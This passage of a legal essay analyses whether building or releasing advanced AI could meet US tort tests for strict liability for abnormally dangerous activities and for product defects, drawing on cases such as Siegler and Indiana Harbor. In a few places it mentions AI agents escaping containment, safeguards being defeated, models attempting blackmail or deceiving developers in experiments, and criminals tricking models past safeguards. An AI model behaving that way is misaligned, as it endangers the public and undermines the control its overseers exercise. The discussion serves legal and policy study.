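In *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, the gasoline fire case, the defendants had good evidence of care. The driver had checked the hitch, lights, air hoses and tires before leaving, and experts testified that even a very careful inspection would not have revealed the weakness in the metal. Justice Hale reasoned that a hauler's care cannot protect the public from hidden defects in the equipment, other drivers or faults in the road. He also gave a reason unrelated to the size of the risk, which was that a gasoline fire tends to destroy the evidence, so requiring proof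 of carelessness would often prevent even the victims of careless haulers from recovering damages. Justice Rosellini, concurring, added that a hauler can spread the loss among its customers and is better placed than a victim to pursue the manufacturer of a defective part.

The leading case on the other side is the Seventh Circuit's *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). In January 1979 Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, into a railroad tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs, spilling between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons and forcing about 3,000 people to leave temporarily, according to the trial judge's order. The railroad that ran the yard sued Cyanamid for the cost of the cleanup. It claimed that Cyanamid had maintained the leased car negligently and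 that shipping the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous. The trial judge relied heavily on the section 520 factors and ruled for the railroad on strict liability, as the law professor Alan Sykes recounts.

Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, reversed that ruling. He treated negligence as the normal rule. If reasonable care can prevent an accident, the threat of a negligence suit gives a company enough reason to take it. Strict liability is useful when care will not prevent the accident, because it gives the company a reason to move the activity elsewhere, do less of it or stop it.

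Applying this to the spill, Posner reasoned that acrylonitrile does not eat through a sound tank, so the leak must have come from poor maintenance or inspection, which negligence law could deal with. It was also unclear whether shippers should send the chemical around Chicago, because American rail lines converge on big cities and a detour would mean a longer trip, possibly on worse track. He distinguished *Siegler* because the gasoline explosion there had destroyed the evidence and the defendants had hauled the gasoline themselves. Here, the leaking car survived for inspection, and Cyanamid had only shipped the chemical. The railroad was left with its negligence claim.

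Posner's argument is persuasive where inspectors can find a fault and a careful firm would fix it. But better care by somebody would prevent most accidents, perhaps including the one in *Siegler*, so a court that considers only whether care could have prevented the accident will hardly ever impose strict liability. The Restatement tests depend instead on how much risk remains across the whole activity when people are careful.

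Some risk always remains, so courts also have to decide how much remaining risk makes an activity abnormally dangerous. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.* (1984), a contractor laying telephone cable had allegedly damaged a two-inch gas pipe. Seven years later, gas from the pipe traveled several blocks under frozen ground and exploded when a man lit his stove. Washington's highest court held that piping gas was not abnormally dangerous. It read the third factor as covering only a *high* degree of risk, and thought that inspections, corrosion control and an odor added to the gas could bring the risk below that level.

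The court counted government safety rules as a reason against strict liability because they help reduce the risk. In *Koos*, Linde counted strict rules on open burning as a reason for it because they showed that legislators had recognized an exceptional danger. Safety rules weaken the case for strict liability if they reliably prevent accidents, but support it if they only reduce a serious danger. Linde also held that a permit to burn did not excuse the farmer from paying.

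### Common usage and the description of the activity

Strict liability may not apply to a very dangerous activity if the activity is a matter of common usage. The comments to section 520 define this as an activity that most people, or many people in the community, customarily carry on. Driving is an example. Courts have had more trouble classifying services that few firms provide but nearly everyone uses.

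In *New Meadows*, the court treated piping gas as common because about 160 million Americans used gas at home, even though few companies ran pipelines. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), the same court looked at the number of operators instead of customers. A helicopter spraying pesticide on one farm had contaminated the crops of organic farmers next door. Aerial spraying was routine in that valley, but the court noted that only about 287 aircraft did it and held that it was not common usage. Linde's test in *Koos* offers a way to reconcile the two decisions. Under that test, an activity is common if nearly everyone does it or expects someone to do it for them. Households expect someone to supply them with gas, but not to burn or spray a field for them, although they may eat the crops grown there.

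Shavell (2024) argues that the law should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. Hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas all cause serious harm, and he sees no good reason to exempt them from strict liability because they are widespread. He also traces the requirement to the first Restatement, in the 1930s, and says it appears to have been invented there. A common defense of the requirement is that people who impose the same risk on one another, as drivers do, also share the benefits, so shifting losses among them achieves little. This argument works for driving but less well for construction or gas pipelines, where one company imposes a risk on many people who impose none on it.

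The result can also depend on how the parties describe the activity. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon* (1991), a landowner sued over gasoline that had leaked from old underground tanks at a filling station. Storing gasoline underground is common, and sound tanks and regular tests make it reasonably safe. The landowner instead described the activity as storing gasoline in worn-out tanks, which no amount of care can make safe. The judge rejected that description because it included the alleged carelessness. Otherwise, a plaintiff could turn any car accident into a strict liability case by calling the activity "driving too fast". The judge therefore considered the activity in its normal condition, without defects. This approach rules out descriptions that assume someone was at fault, but the parties can still choose among many others. In *Indiana Harbor*, for example, "transporting chemicals"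 and "transporting acrylonitrile through Chicago" are both fair descriptions of what happened, but the second sounds much more dangerous.

### Limits on strict liability

Section 519 limits strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.* (1942), an irrigation company was blasting 100 yards from a mink farm in Utah. The noise frightened the mother mink, which killed 230 of their young. Although the blasting had caused the deaths, the farmer lost because blasting is dangerous due to flying rock and shock waves, not its effect on nervous animals. The court added that he would have had a claim if the shock wave itself had killed the young mink.

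The harm must also be physical. The Restatement (Second) covers harm to people, land and belongings, and the Restatement (Third) covers "physical harm", meaning bodily injury and property damage. As in negligence, lost income counts if it follows from physical damage. The organic farmers in *Langan* lost their certification, and with it their market, after a test found 1.4 parts per million of pesticide in their plants. They recovered $5,500 because the spray had landed on their crops, even though the residue was below the federal limit of 2.0 for tomatoes and beans.

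Courts disagree about whether strict liability applies when someone else's act sets off the harm. In a separate opinion in *Siegler*, Rosellini wrote that the hauler should not be strictly liable if another driver carelessly hit the truck. The majority in *New Meadows* relied on his opinion when it noted that a contractor had damaged the gas pipe. Rosellini's view is hard to reconcile with the main opinion in *Siegler*, which includes careless third parties among the dangers that make hauling gasoline unsafe. It is also contrary to section 522 of the Restatement (Second), which imposes strict liability even if the harm is caused by the unexpected act of an animal, a force of nature or a third person, including a reckless one.

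Alaska's highest court went further in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Insurance* (1978). Thieves broke into a storage building that held about 80,000 pounds of explosives and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. The court held the company storing the explosives strictly liable even though the thieves had acted deliberately, because the risk of an explosion was what made storage dangerous. It also declined to apply the six factors to explosives. In the opinion, which Justia publishes, the court noted that the Restatement (Second) has no automatic rule of liability for storing explosives, but it kept the older rule that whoever stores them is liable if they explode.

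A careless victim can still recover damages, but under section 25 of the Restatement (Third), a court reduces them by the victim's share of the responsibility. In *Siegler*, the defendants presented evidence that Carol House had passed another vehicle at about 45 miles per hour, then slowed somewhat but was still above the limit of 35 when she reached the spilled gasoline.

Under section 24 of the Restatement (Third), strict liability does not protect someone who comes into contact with the danger in order to gain something from it. Courts reach similar results in cases about wild animals, whose owners are also strictly liable. In *Rosenbloom v. Hanour Corp.* (1998), a California nightclub hired an aquarium company to move a shark that had outgrown its tank. The company's employee took hold of the tail, and the shark bit his arm. The club owed him nothing because it had hired experts to deal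 with that danger, and the court held that his inexperience with sharks made no difference. A customer bitten while walking past the tank would have had a much better claim.

### Activities and products

The doctrine applies to activities, although lawyers and commentators sometimes speak of an "abnormally dangerous product". Posner explained in *Indiana Harbor* that the test is whether moving acrylonitrile through a city is abnormally dangerous, not whether the chemical itself is. A contractor who blasts with dynamite, for example, is strictly liable for the damage, and so is a manufacturer whose own store of dynamite explodes. But a manufacturer that sells non-defective dynamite to the contractor is generally not strictly liable for what the contractor does with it. If the dynamite was defective, the victim can bring a product liability claim.

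Courts have mostly followed this rule in suits against makers and sellers of dangerous goods. vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016) describes a 2005 hydrogen sulfide case in which a federal court in Nebraska followed *Indiana Harbor* and confined section 519 to activities. Illinois Courts' notes to the state's standard jury instructions give the example of *City of Bloomington v. Westinghouse* (1989), in which a federal appeals court held that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous. The manufacturer had sold the PCBs to another firm, whose waste caused the pollution.

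The distinction is harder to apply to handguns, because a gun can injure people while working exactly as its maker intended. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court considered two Louisiana suits against handgun makers, one brought by the mother of a murdered student. The trial judge in her case had been willing to let a jury decide whether selling handguns to the general public was "ultrahazardous", the older term for abnormally dangerous, but the appeals court was not. It held that under Louisiana law an ultrahazardous activity had to involve land, cause the injury directly and be dangerous even without anyone's misconduct. Selling a handgun met none of these conditions, since nobody is hurt until someone fires the gun.

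Maryland's highest court reached the same conclusion about the doctrine that year in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries*. A robber had shot Olen Kelley, who sued the companies behind the gun. The court tied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to the use of land and would not extend it to making or selling handguns. Ordinary product liability did not apply either, because the gun had no defect. But the court created a new form of strict liability for makers and sellers of "Saturday Night Specials", cheap and easily hidden handguns that it thought were of little use except to criminals. Maryland's legislature abolished that liability in 1988.

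The trial judge in the Louisiana case had a point, since selling guns is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word. The better reason for the courts' position is that the seller usually has no control over the product when it does harm. If selling something dangerous were enough for strict liability, the makers of dynamite, gasoline and guns would be liable for whatever their customers did, and product liability's defect requirement would mean little for such goods. The argument is weaker when a seller keeps control after the sale, which the makers of guns and PCBs did not.

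### England, Australia, Europe and China

English judges have narrowed the rule in *Rylands* so far that, according to Estates Gazette, it declined almost to extinction in the twentieth century. One cause was that a "non-natural" use came to mean, as Brennan explains, a special use that brings increased danger to others, which excludes ordinary uses of land. Brennan also notes that statutes now govern much of the liability for hazardous activities. Since 1994 a claimant has also had to show that the kind of damage was foreseeable.

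In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), water from a council's pipe washed away an embankment supporting a gas main. The council's lawyer suggested several changes to the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the boldest of which was to absorb it into negligence. The House of Lords kept the rule but held that it did not apply, because supplying water to a block of flats was an ordinary use of land. It also confirmed that the rule does not cover personal injury, so the fire that killed Carol House would fall outside it.

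Australia's High Court had already gone further in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), abandoning *Rylands* as a separate rule and deciding the case in negligence. A contractor's welding had set fire to insulating material in a warehouse, and the fire ruined a company's frozen vegetables. The court softened the change by holding that someone who brings a dangerous substance or activity onto land cannot escape liability by delegating the work to a contractor. The company won, and the mine owner in *Rylands* might have won on the same ground, since the engineer and contractor there had been careless.

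The Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model that a group of scholars published in 2005, contain a general clause much like the one in the Restatement (Third). Under article 5:101, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for damage characteristic of its risk. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk despite all due care and is not a matter of common usage.

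Article 1236 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, is a general clause that makes anyone who engages in highly dangerous operations liable for the damage they cause. It has no exception for common usage. The articles that follow set specific rules for nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosive and toxic materials, high-voltage electricity and high-speed rail.

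## Does building or releasing advanced AI meet the test?

No court appears to have decided whether building or releasing advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro wrote in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (July 2026) that it was only a matter of time before someone tried the argument in court. The early chatbot suits, such as the one over Adam Raine's death, rely on negligence and product liability instead. A German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, but on the ground that they were an expression of Google's own business, as Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026).

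Weil, the main advocate of strict liability, makes the case for it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper first posted in 2024 and due to appear in the Oregon Law Review. He thinks courts should apply strict liability to AI if the evidence of danger persuades them. For that reason, he rejected as inaccurate a critic's claim that even he thought advanced AI very unlikely to fit the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. But he accepts that strict liability is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine", and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation.

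### Which activity?

A plaintiff could sue over training a model, running it inside the developer's firm, releasing it or using it day to day. Some of these activities may meet the test while others do not.

A model that only predicts text in a data center can do little physical damage outside it. Training and internal use become more dangerous when the developer lets the model run programs and use a network, because an agent can then reach outside systems before its release. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, compares this situation to *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which mill owners' reservoir flooded a mine. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), he suggests suing a company that builds software to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, and then loses control of it. The comparison is good because the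 developer, like the mill owners, keeps the dangerous thing for its own purposes and has sole charge of it. But an escape alone is no longer enough for American courts, so the plaintiff would still have to prove that the danger was great enough for strict liability.

Release is harder to fit into the doctrine, which generally doesn't apply to sellers of dangerous goods. A developer that offers hosted access can't rely on this rule so easily, because it keeps running the model for its customers. In that respect it is more like the company that hauled gasoline in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* than the company that built the trailer. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to a manufacturer that sells dynamite and has no control over it afterward. The doctrine therefore fits hosted access better than open-weight release, even though the developer has more ways to prevent harm when it hosts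 the model.

Day-to-day use is the activity least likely to meet the test. Most people ask agents to do things like write code or book a flight, and no judge is likely to call that abnormally dangerous. The water company in the flood example might be different because it connected its agent to live valves.

The answer also depends on how the activity is described. "Running an agent that can attack a power grid without human help" sounds more dangerous than "developing software". A plaintiff can't describe the activity as "releasing an undertested model", because that description includes the alleged carelessness. Describing the activity by what the model can do avoids that problem. Some advocates would limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities.

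Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate models that meet the test from those that don't. One model might be able to carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, another to find security flaws in sophisticated code, and a third to find them only in simple code. These models differ in how much risk they create, which a court would consider in negligence anyway. The same objection applies to much of the existing doctrine, since hauling gasoline and piping gas also differ in degree and courts have treated them differently. But an AI model's abilities can grow after release, so its developer might not know in advance whether it would meet the test.

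### A hospital algorithm as a test case

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies all six factors of the Restatement (Second) to an algorithm much simpler than a frontier model. American hospitals use the algorithm to select patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and appointments. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, partly because they had less access to it, so the algorithm tended to select white patients over sicker Black patients.

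Henson concludes that the tool arguably satisfies three of the factors: it creates a high risk of harm, the harm is likely to be great, and reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. On the last point, she notes that the manufacturer and the researchers reduced the measured bias by 84 percent by changing what the algorithm predicted, but 16 percent remained. The other factors are less favorable to strict liability, because the tool is widely used, it was made for hospitals, and a court would probably find that its value outweighs its danger.

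The example doesn't support Henson's conclusion very well, because an 84 percent reduction suggests that care works. She also accepts that a court might find the harm foreseeable, since spending is an obviously flawed measure of need, and in that case negligence might be enough. Her estimate of the harm is also wrong. The study found that removing the bias would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Henson treats the difference, 28.8 percent, as the proportion of all 6,079 Black patients in the study who missed out on extra care, and arrives at about 1,750 people. But the percentages describe the makeup of the selected group, so they can't be applied to all the Black patients.

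It is also unclear whether her analysis would make the developer liable. She attributes the danger to doctors' use of the tool, which suggests that the hospital is the party carrying on the activity.

More generally, she proposes changing the test for AI by dropping the factors of common usage and place and adding a new one, whether the harm was impossible to foresee even with reasonable care. Her best example is a study in which AI systems learned to identify patients' race from medical images without being trained to, and the researchers could not explain how. If a diagnostic tool misdiagnosed Black patients more often because of this ability, a careful developer might have had no reason to expect it.

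This proposal conflicts with the Restatement (Third), which requires a *foreseeable* risk. If only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as in negligence, Henson's new factor would matter mainly when nobody anticipated even the general kind of harm that occurred. Strict liability would still compensate the victim in those cases, but it is harder to see how a developer could plan or insure for the risk.

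### How much risk remains after reasonable care?

Weil thinks a court applying the Restatement (Third) would mainly have to decide whether the remaining risk is "highly significant". He believes the evidence supports finding that it is for catastrophic misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), but he expects the point to be controversial.

The evidence has grown since he first wrote. The UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in all the safeguards it tested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which argues for slowing AI development, asserts that nobody knows how to keep people reliably in control of the most capable systems. Among practicing lawyers, Hawthorne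 advises companies in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

Desai adds that some of the evidence against developers comes from the developers themselves. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it devoted many pages to the extraordinary risks its frontier models could pose. The filing would help a plaintiff prove that Anthropic knew about the danger, but it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because companies selling shares have good legal reasons to list even remote risks.

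The containment failures are also ambiguous evidence for strict liability. Porcaro uses OpenAI's July 2026 break-in as an example of a risk that nobody can fully eliminate. But he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. Those facts suggest carelessness, and under Judge Posner's reasoning in *Indiana Harbor*, such a case would be left to negligence. Failures at several organizations in quick succession are better evidence for strict liability, especially since one of those organizations exists to test AI safety. A court would still want to know whether each had taken reasonable precautions.

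The defense can point out that risk varies widely between models, and that the strongest safeguards took the institute longer to defeat. Other evidence comes from artificial experiments in which models attempted blackmail or tried to deceive their developers. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers disagree about what these results mean. A judge could reasonably conclude that a developer's most capable agent creates a highly significant risk while its ordinary chatbot does not.

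Critics of strict liability also argue that advanced AI is not conspicuously dangerous in the way that blasting and keeping wild animals are. People have seen the harm those activities do and experts agree about the risk, but nobody has seen advanced AI cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely one is. Henson responds with the example of nuclear energy. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, it described the field as one with "unknown factors", and the Restatement (Second) later gave atomic energy as an example of an activity that necessarily involves a major risk. So a court need not wait for a disaster. But the bomb had already shown what atomic energy could do, whereas the worst predictions about AI depend on abilities and behavior that are still in dispute.

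The size of the disagreement matters because even a small probability of severe harm can be significant. Suppose a model could cause $10 billion in physical damage. If the plaintiff's expert puts the chance at one in a hundred, the expected loss is $100 million. If the developer's expert puts it at one in ten million, the expected loss is $1,000, about the same as for one of the field fires in *Koos v. Roth*. The judge has no long record of similar models from which to tell which expert is closer.

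A plaintiff doesn't have to show that the developer was wrong to build the model. The Restatement (Second) comments that an activity may be worth carrying on despite its unavoidable risk, in which case the person who carries it on must pay for the harm. If the activity is not worth the risk, carrying it on at all may be negligent. This answers the possible defense that a developer could always eliminate the risk by not building the model. The same argument would exempt blasting, which is subject to strict liability even though a blaster could eliminate the risk by not blasting.

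### Is frontier AI in common usage?

Weil considers the requirement that an activity not be in common usage the easier one to meet. He writes that training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not activities of common usage", at least with current technology, because they need so much computing power. Desai calls common usage a "hitch", but thinks lawyers could make a strong case that rogue AI is not in common usage if most people have no access to it.

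The precedents support Weil only if courts count the firms that develop models, as the court in *Langan v. Valicopters* counted 287 crop-spraying aircraft. Far fewer than 287 firms train frontier models. But courts could instead count customers, as in *New Meadows*, the gas pipe case, and more than a billion people use AI. A judge applying the *Koos* test could well find that people now expect someone to train and run their chatbots.

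That reasoning is harder to apply to a powerful unreleased agent that a developer runs internally. Few organizations have such an agent, and the public does not expect anyone to run one on its behalf, so internal use is probably uncommon whichever way the court measures it.

Ramakrishnan argues that common usage will become a greater obstacle as dangerous capabilities spread. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was very good at hacking, was "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and Chinese open-weight models to do so within a year and a half.

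The spread of a capability among developers may not be enough to make the activity common, though. Fifty firms training such models would still be fewer than the crop sprayers in *Langan*. Ramakrishnan's prediction is more convincing for open-weight models, which ordinary companies and individuals can run. The prediction also implies, oddly, that developers could escape strict liability because many others had begun to impose the same danger.

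Henson would prefer to drop the requirement. One reason for the requirement is that people tend to accept familiar risks, but she argues that the public can't accept risks it does not know about. In a Pew survey published in 2023, only 30 percent of Americans correctly identified all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. Her argument still works for algorithms that hospitals and insurance companies use out of public view, but it is less persuasive for chatbots, which people knowingly use.

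She also points to aviation. Although flying is common, a separate section of the Restatement (Second) imposes strict liability when an aircraft harms people or property on the ground. Its stated reason is that people on the ground have nowhere to hide from a falling plane. A person whose water supply depends on an AI agent may be equally unable to avoid it. The aviation rule shows that common activities can justify strict liability, but because it is a special exception, it doesn't give courts an easy way to bypass the general test.

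### Value and place

In states that follow the Restatement (Second), the developer can also argue that its model is worth the danger. The argument would be strong for a general-purpose model that helps with medicine, programming and research. Ramakrishnan thinks it may even apply to a model with dangerous hacking abilities, because releasing the model could help defenders find and fix security flaws before criminals exploit them. As he says, it is an open empirical question whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

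A judge could also follow Justice Linde in *Koos* and refuse to weigh the activity's value. In states that follow the Restatement (Third), value is not a factor. The economic version of the argument, that developers do not capture all the benefits they create, is more a reason to choose negligence as a policy than a reason AI fails the test.

Location matters less for software than for explosives, and Henson would drop the location factor because where an AI system physically runs has little to do with the risk. A judge who had to apply the factor might instead consider, for example, whether the developer ran the system on an isolated machine or gave it internet access.

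### Physical harm and the right kind of danger

Porcaro wants the doctrine to cover risks to digital infrastructure, but accepts that its traditional focus on physical harm makes this difficult. He thinks it could extend that far, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm. Henson would keep the traditional limit and exclude purely economic loss.

The limit matters because AI agents do so much of their work on computers. *How Should AI Liability Work* describes an implicit "liability wall" around software, which exists partly because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down a ventilator, the injured patient has suffered the kind of harm the test requires, but patients whose records it copies probably have not. The flooded householders could satisfy this requirement, but the shopkeepers who lost only sales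 could not.

The harm must also result from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous, which is why the mink farmer lost in *Madsen*. Suppose a court held that releasing a certain model was abnormally dangerous because it could help someone design a deadly virus. The householders could not use that ruling, because a virus did not cause their flood. They would need a court to hold that the release was abnormally dangerous because agents could act unpredictably on real equipment.

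The same limit would exclude many of the people now suing AI companies. Desai mentions a suit filed in October 2026 by parents who allege that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, leading to her death. Her death is physical harm, but bad medical advice is not the danger most advocates have in mind when they compare frontier AI to dynamite. The parents would probably have to rely on negligence or product liability even if a court accepted the comparison.

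### When a criminal uses the model

So far the agent has done something its user did not want. Suppose instead that a criminal tricks a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards and uses it to open the water company's valves. The developer will argue that the criminal, not the model, is the proximate cause of the flood.

In negligence, another person's deliberate crime often ends the defendant's responsibility, but not if the defendant should have guarded against that crime. Courts disagree about the rule in strict liability. The closest precedent favoring the victim is *Yukon Equipment*, in which a company had to pay after thieves blew up its explosives.

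Whether releasing a model is abnormally dangerous should depend partly on the kind of misuse it enables. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and another that sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software to more computers. He thinks virtually no court would hold either developer liable merely for enabling the crime, and he is probably right. Teaching programming and sending email are ordinary, useful abilities, and they don't make releasing a model abnormally dangerous.

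A model that can design a new pathogen by itself is different. If a court found its release abnormally dangerous because someone might use it to make a weapon, the developer should still be liable when someone does, since the crime exploits the danger that justified strict liability. The court in *Yukon Equipment* reasoned the same way.

The developer's better argument is that it only supplied the model. Courts have protected gun makers on this ground. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. The Restatement (Third) similarly comments that selling guns is not dangerous in itself. Even in negligence cases, courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses. Ramakrishnan takes these decisions as a sign of how reluctant courts are to hold sellers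 liable for what their customers do.

Weil distinguishes guns from AI because nobody can make a gun that works for self-defense but not for murder, whereas developers can build safeguards that block some harmful uses of a model and permit good ones. This is a good reason to expect more of developers than of gun makers, but a weaker reason for strict liability, because a developer that could have built a better safeguard may already be liable for negligence. Strict liability adds something only when a careful developer's safeguards fail anyway.

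When the developer hosts the model, the plaintiff has another answer to the comparison with guns. Unlike a gun maker, the developer still has the model, runs it on machines it owns or rents, and can refuse the criminal's next request. A judge could therefore regard the developer as still carrying on the dangerous activity when the criminal misused its service.

Open-weight release makes the criminal's conduct more foreseeable but weakens the developer's control. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warned in a 2024 RAND primer that people with access to the weights could remove a model's safeguards, so a developer that publishes them can hardly claim to be surprised when someone does. Weil thinks the developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with a modified version, and he has a good case on foreseeability alone.

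But the developer no longer runs the model, and the rule about sellers still favors the developer. To win, a plaintiff would have to persuade the court that publishing the weights is itself the dangerous activity, because anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. This theory is coherent and describes the risk better than a comparison with selling a single gun, but the court would have to depart from decisions applying the test to the use of a dangerous thing, not its distribution. The plaintiff's case is even harder if several people have retrained and passed on the model before the criminal gets it.

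Weil also thinks that if a developer publishes a model and a rival learns from it, rushes out a careless product and hurts someone, the victim could not plausibly sue the first developer, even though publishing the model made the accident more likely.

If a criminal steals the weights, the developer has not chosen to supply him, so the rule about sellers does not help it, and *Yukon Equipment* seems to be a close precedent. But the thieves in that case set off the explosives where the company had stored them. A court might be less willing to hold a developer strictly liable when a thief takes the weights to another country and uses them months later. The victim could still argue that the developer was negligent in guarding them.

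### What a court could do without a statute

State courts can extend strict liability on their own authority, as Maine's highest court did for blasting in *Dyer*. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have the best chance if a powerful agent escaped from the developer's internal test and caused physical damage. The developer would have had sole control of the agent, few others would be doing anything similar, and no customer or criminal would have helped cause the harm. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the risk was highly significant even with reasonable care, and Weil's concession suggests that many judges would hesitate.

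A court could extend the rule somewhat beyond that case by treating hosted access to an especially dangerous model as the developer's own continuing activity, or by holding that a criminal's foreseeable misuse does not break the chain of causation. It would have more trouble covering chatbots that a billion people use without rewriting the common-usage requirement, or covering data theft and financial loss without rewriting the physical-harm requirement. A judge deciding a case about one accident is also poorly placed to set a general threshold for which models the rule covers.

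Legislatures don't face these doctrinal limits. Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for AI but accepts that legislatures are free to impose it on particular capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's model act would declare frontier AI an ultrahazardous activity for catastrophic harms, and Porcaro thinks state legislatures could act without waiting for agreement about existential risk. Legislatures can also remove liability. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products, and it could do the same for AI developers if a court ruled against them.

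## Product liability: strict in name, dependent on a defect

Product liability can also require a careful company to pay if its product was defective when sold. Most American states adopted some version of this rule after it appeared in 1965 as section 402A of the Restatement (Second). The rule could help the householders in the flood example, but they would have to prove that the model was defective. For the most likely kind of defect, that is close to proving that the developer was careless.

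### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked pin in a coupling. Liability for these defects is truly strict. The plaintiff shows the defect by comparing the item with the plans, and the maker must pay even if no inspection could have found the crack.

Software rarely has this kind of defect because copies are normally exact, though a corrupted copy of a model's weights would qualify. A plaintiff could also argue that a model that opens the wrong valves departs from its intended design, especially if the developer has published a description of how the model should behave. The developer would answer that every copy has the same tendency, and that a fault shared by a whole product line is a matter of design. Courts would probably agree, since the plaintiff's argument would make almost any unwanted behavior a manufacturing defect.

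A design defect affects every unit. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The Restatement (Third) favors the risk-utility test and generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

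A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. This claim is useful to a parent who would have kept a child off a chatbot if its maker had disclosed the danger. It is less useful to the householders, who never saw the agent's instructions, though they could argue that a warning would have led the water company to supervise the agent. Warnings can also help the defendant. When OpenAI was sued in *Winters*, a spokesperson pointed out that its terms tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance, according to scenarica's *the warning label*.

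### Why the design test resembles negligence

Suppose a firm sells the pump agent to many water companies, and each installation has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million flood over its working life. Requiring an engineer to confirm every valve change would reduce the chance to 0.2 percent, which would reduce the expected damage by $80,000 per installation. The design without confirmation is probably defective if the engineers' time costs $30,000 per installation, but probably not if it costs $100,000.

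This is the Hand formula applied to a design instead of a precaution, and it leaves the same gap. If the firm includes the confirmation step and a flood happens anyway, the householders have no design claim unless they can find another improvement worth its cost. Ramakrishnan concludes that the risk-utility test and the test for warnings are both quite close to negligence.

Design-defect claims still differ from negligence claims. The jury judges the product rather than the firm's conduct, so a diligent firm that missed a cheap and obvious improvement can lose. In California, the standard jury instruction on risk and benefit also shifts part of the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help plaintiffs suing an AI developer, because the developer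 has most of the evidence.

The consumer expectations test is even better for a plaintiff, because it requires no alternative design. But California courts reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Most people would expect an agent not to flood a street, but they may have no clear expectation of how often one should misread an ambiguous maintenance request.

Product law also has a version of *res ipsa loquitur*. A jury may infer a defect without identifying it if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes don't fully explain it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence is modeled on this doctrine. The householders could use it if the agent opened the storm valves after a clear instruction to leave them shut. They would have more trouble if the engineer's instruction was confusing or the adapting firm had mislabeled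 the valves.

### An alternative design for a trained model

People design some parts of an AI system in the ordinary sense. They write its standing instructions, choose its tools, and decide whether it needs permission to act. Ramakrishnan gives the example of instructing a chatbot to put great weight on pleasing its user, which could lead it to endorse a psychotic delusion. A plaintiff can propose a different instruction and test it on the same model.

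The weights are different because nobody writes them. A plaintiff could argue that the developer should have removed certain data, rewarded different behavior or done more safety training. But each change may alter the model's behavior on thousands of unrelated tasks, and the plaintiff might have to train the changed model to prove that it would have left the valves shut. Few plaintiffs could afford that. A competitor's model that does the same job with fewer serious errors would be better evidence, though the developer would point to whatever its own model does better.

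The real complaint is often that the developer tested too little and released a model with a hidden tendency. Ramakrishnan thinks asking a jury about "an alternative design" in such a case is confusing, or at best a roundabout way to ask how much testing was necessary. Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, argues that choices about training data and testing can support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but worries that jurors will weigh those choices wrongly. Legislation could remove much of the confusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of its model state bill on defective AI, lists human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before deployment as factors in whether a model is defective. But the more a court looks at testing, the more the claim resembles negligence.

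### Is a model a product?

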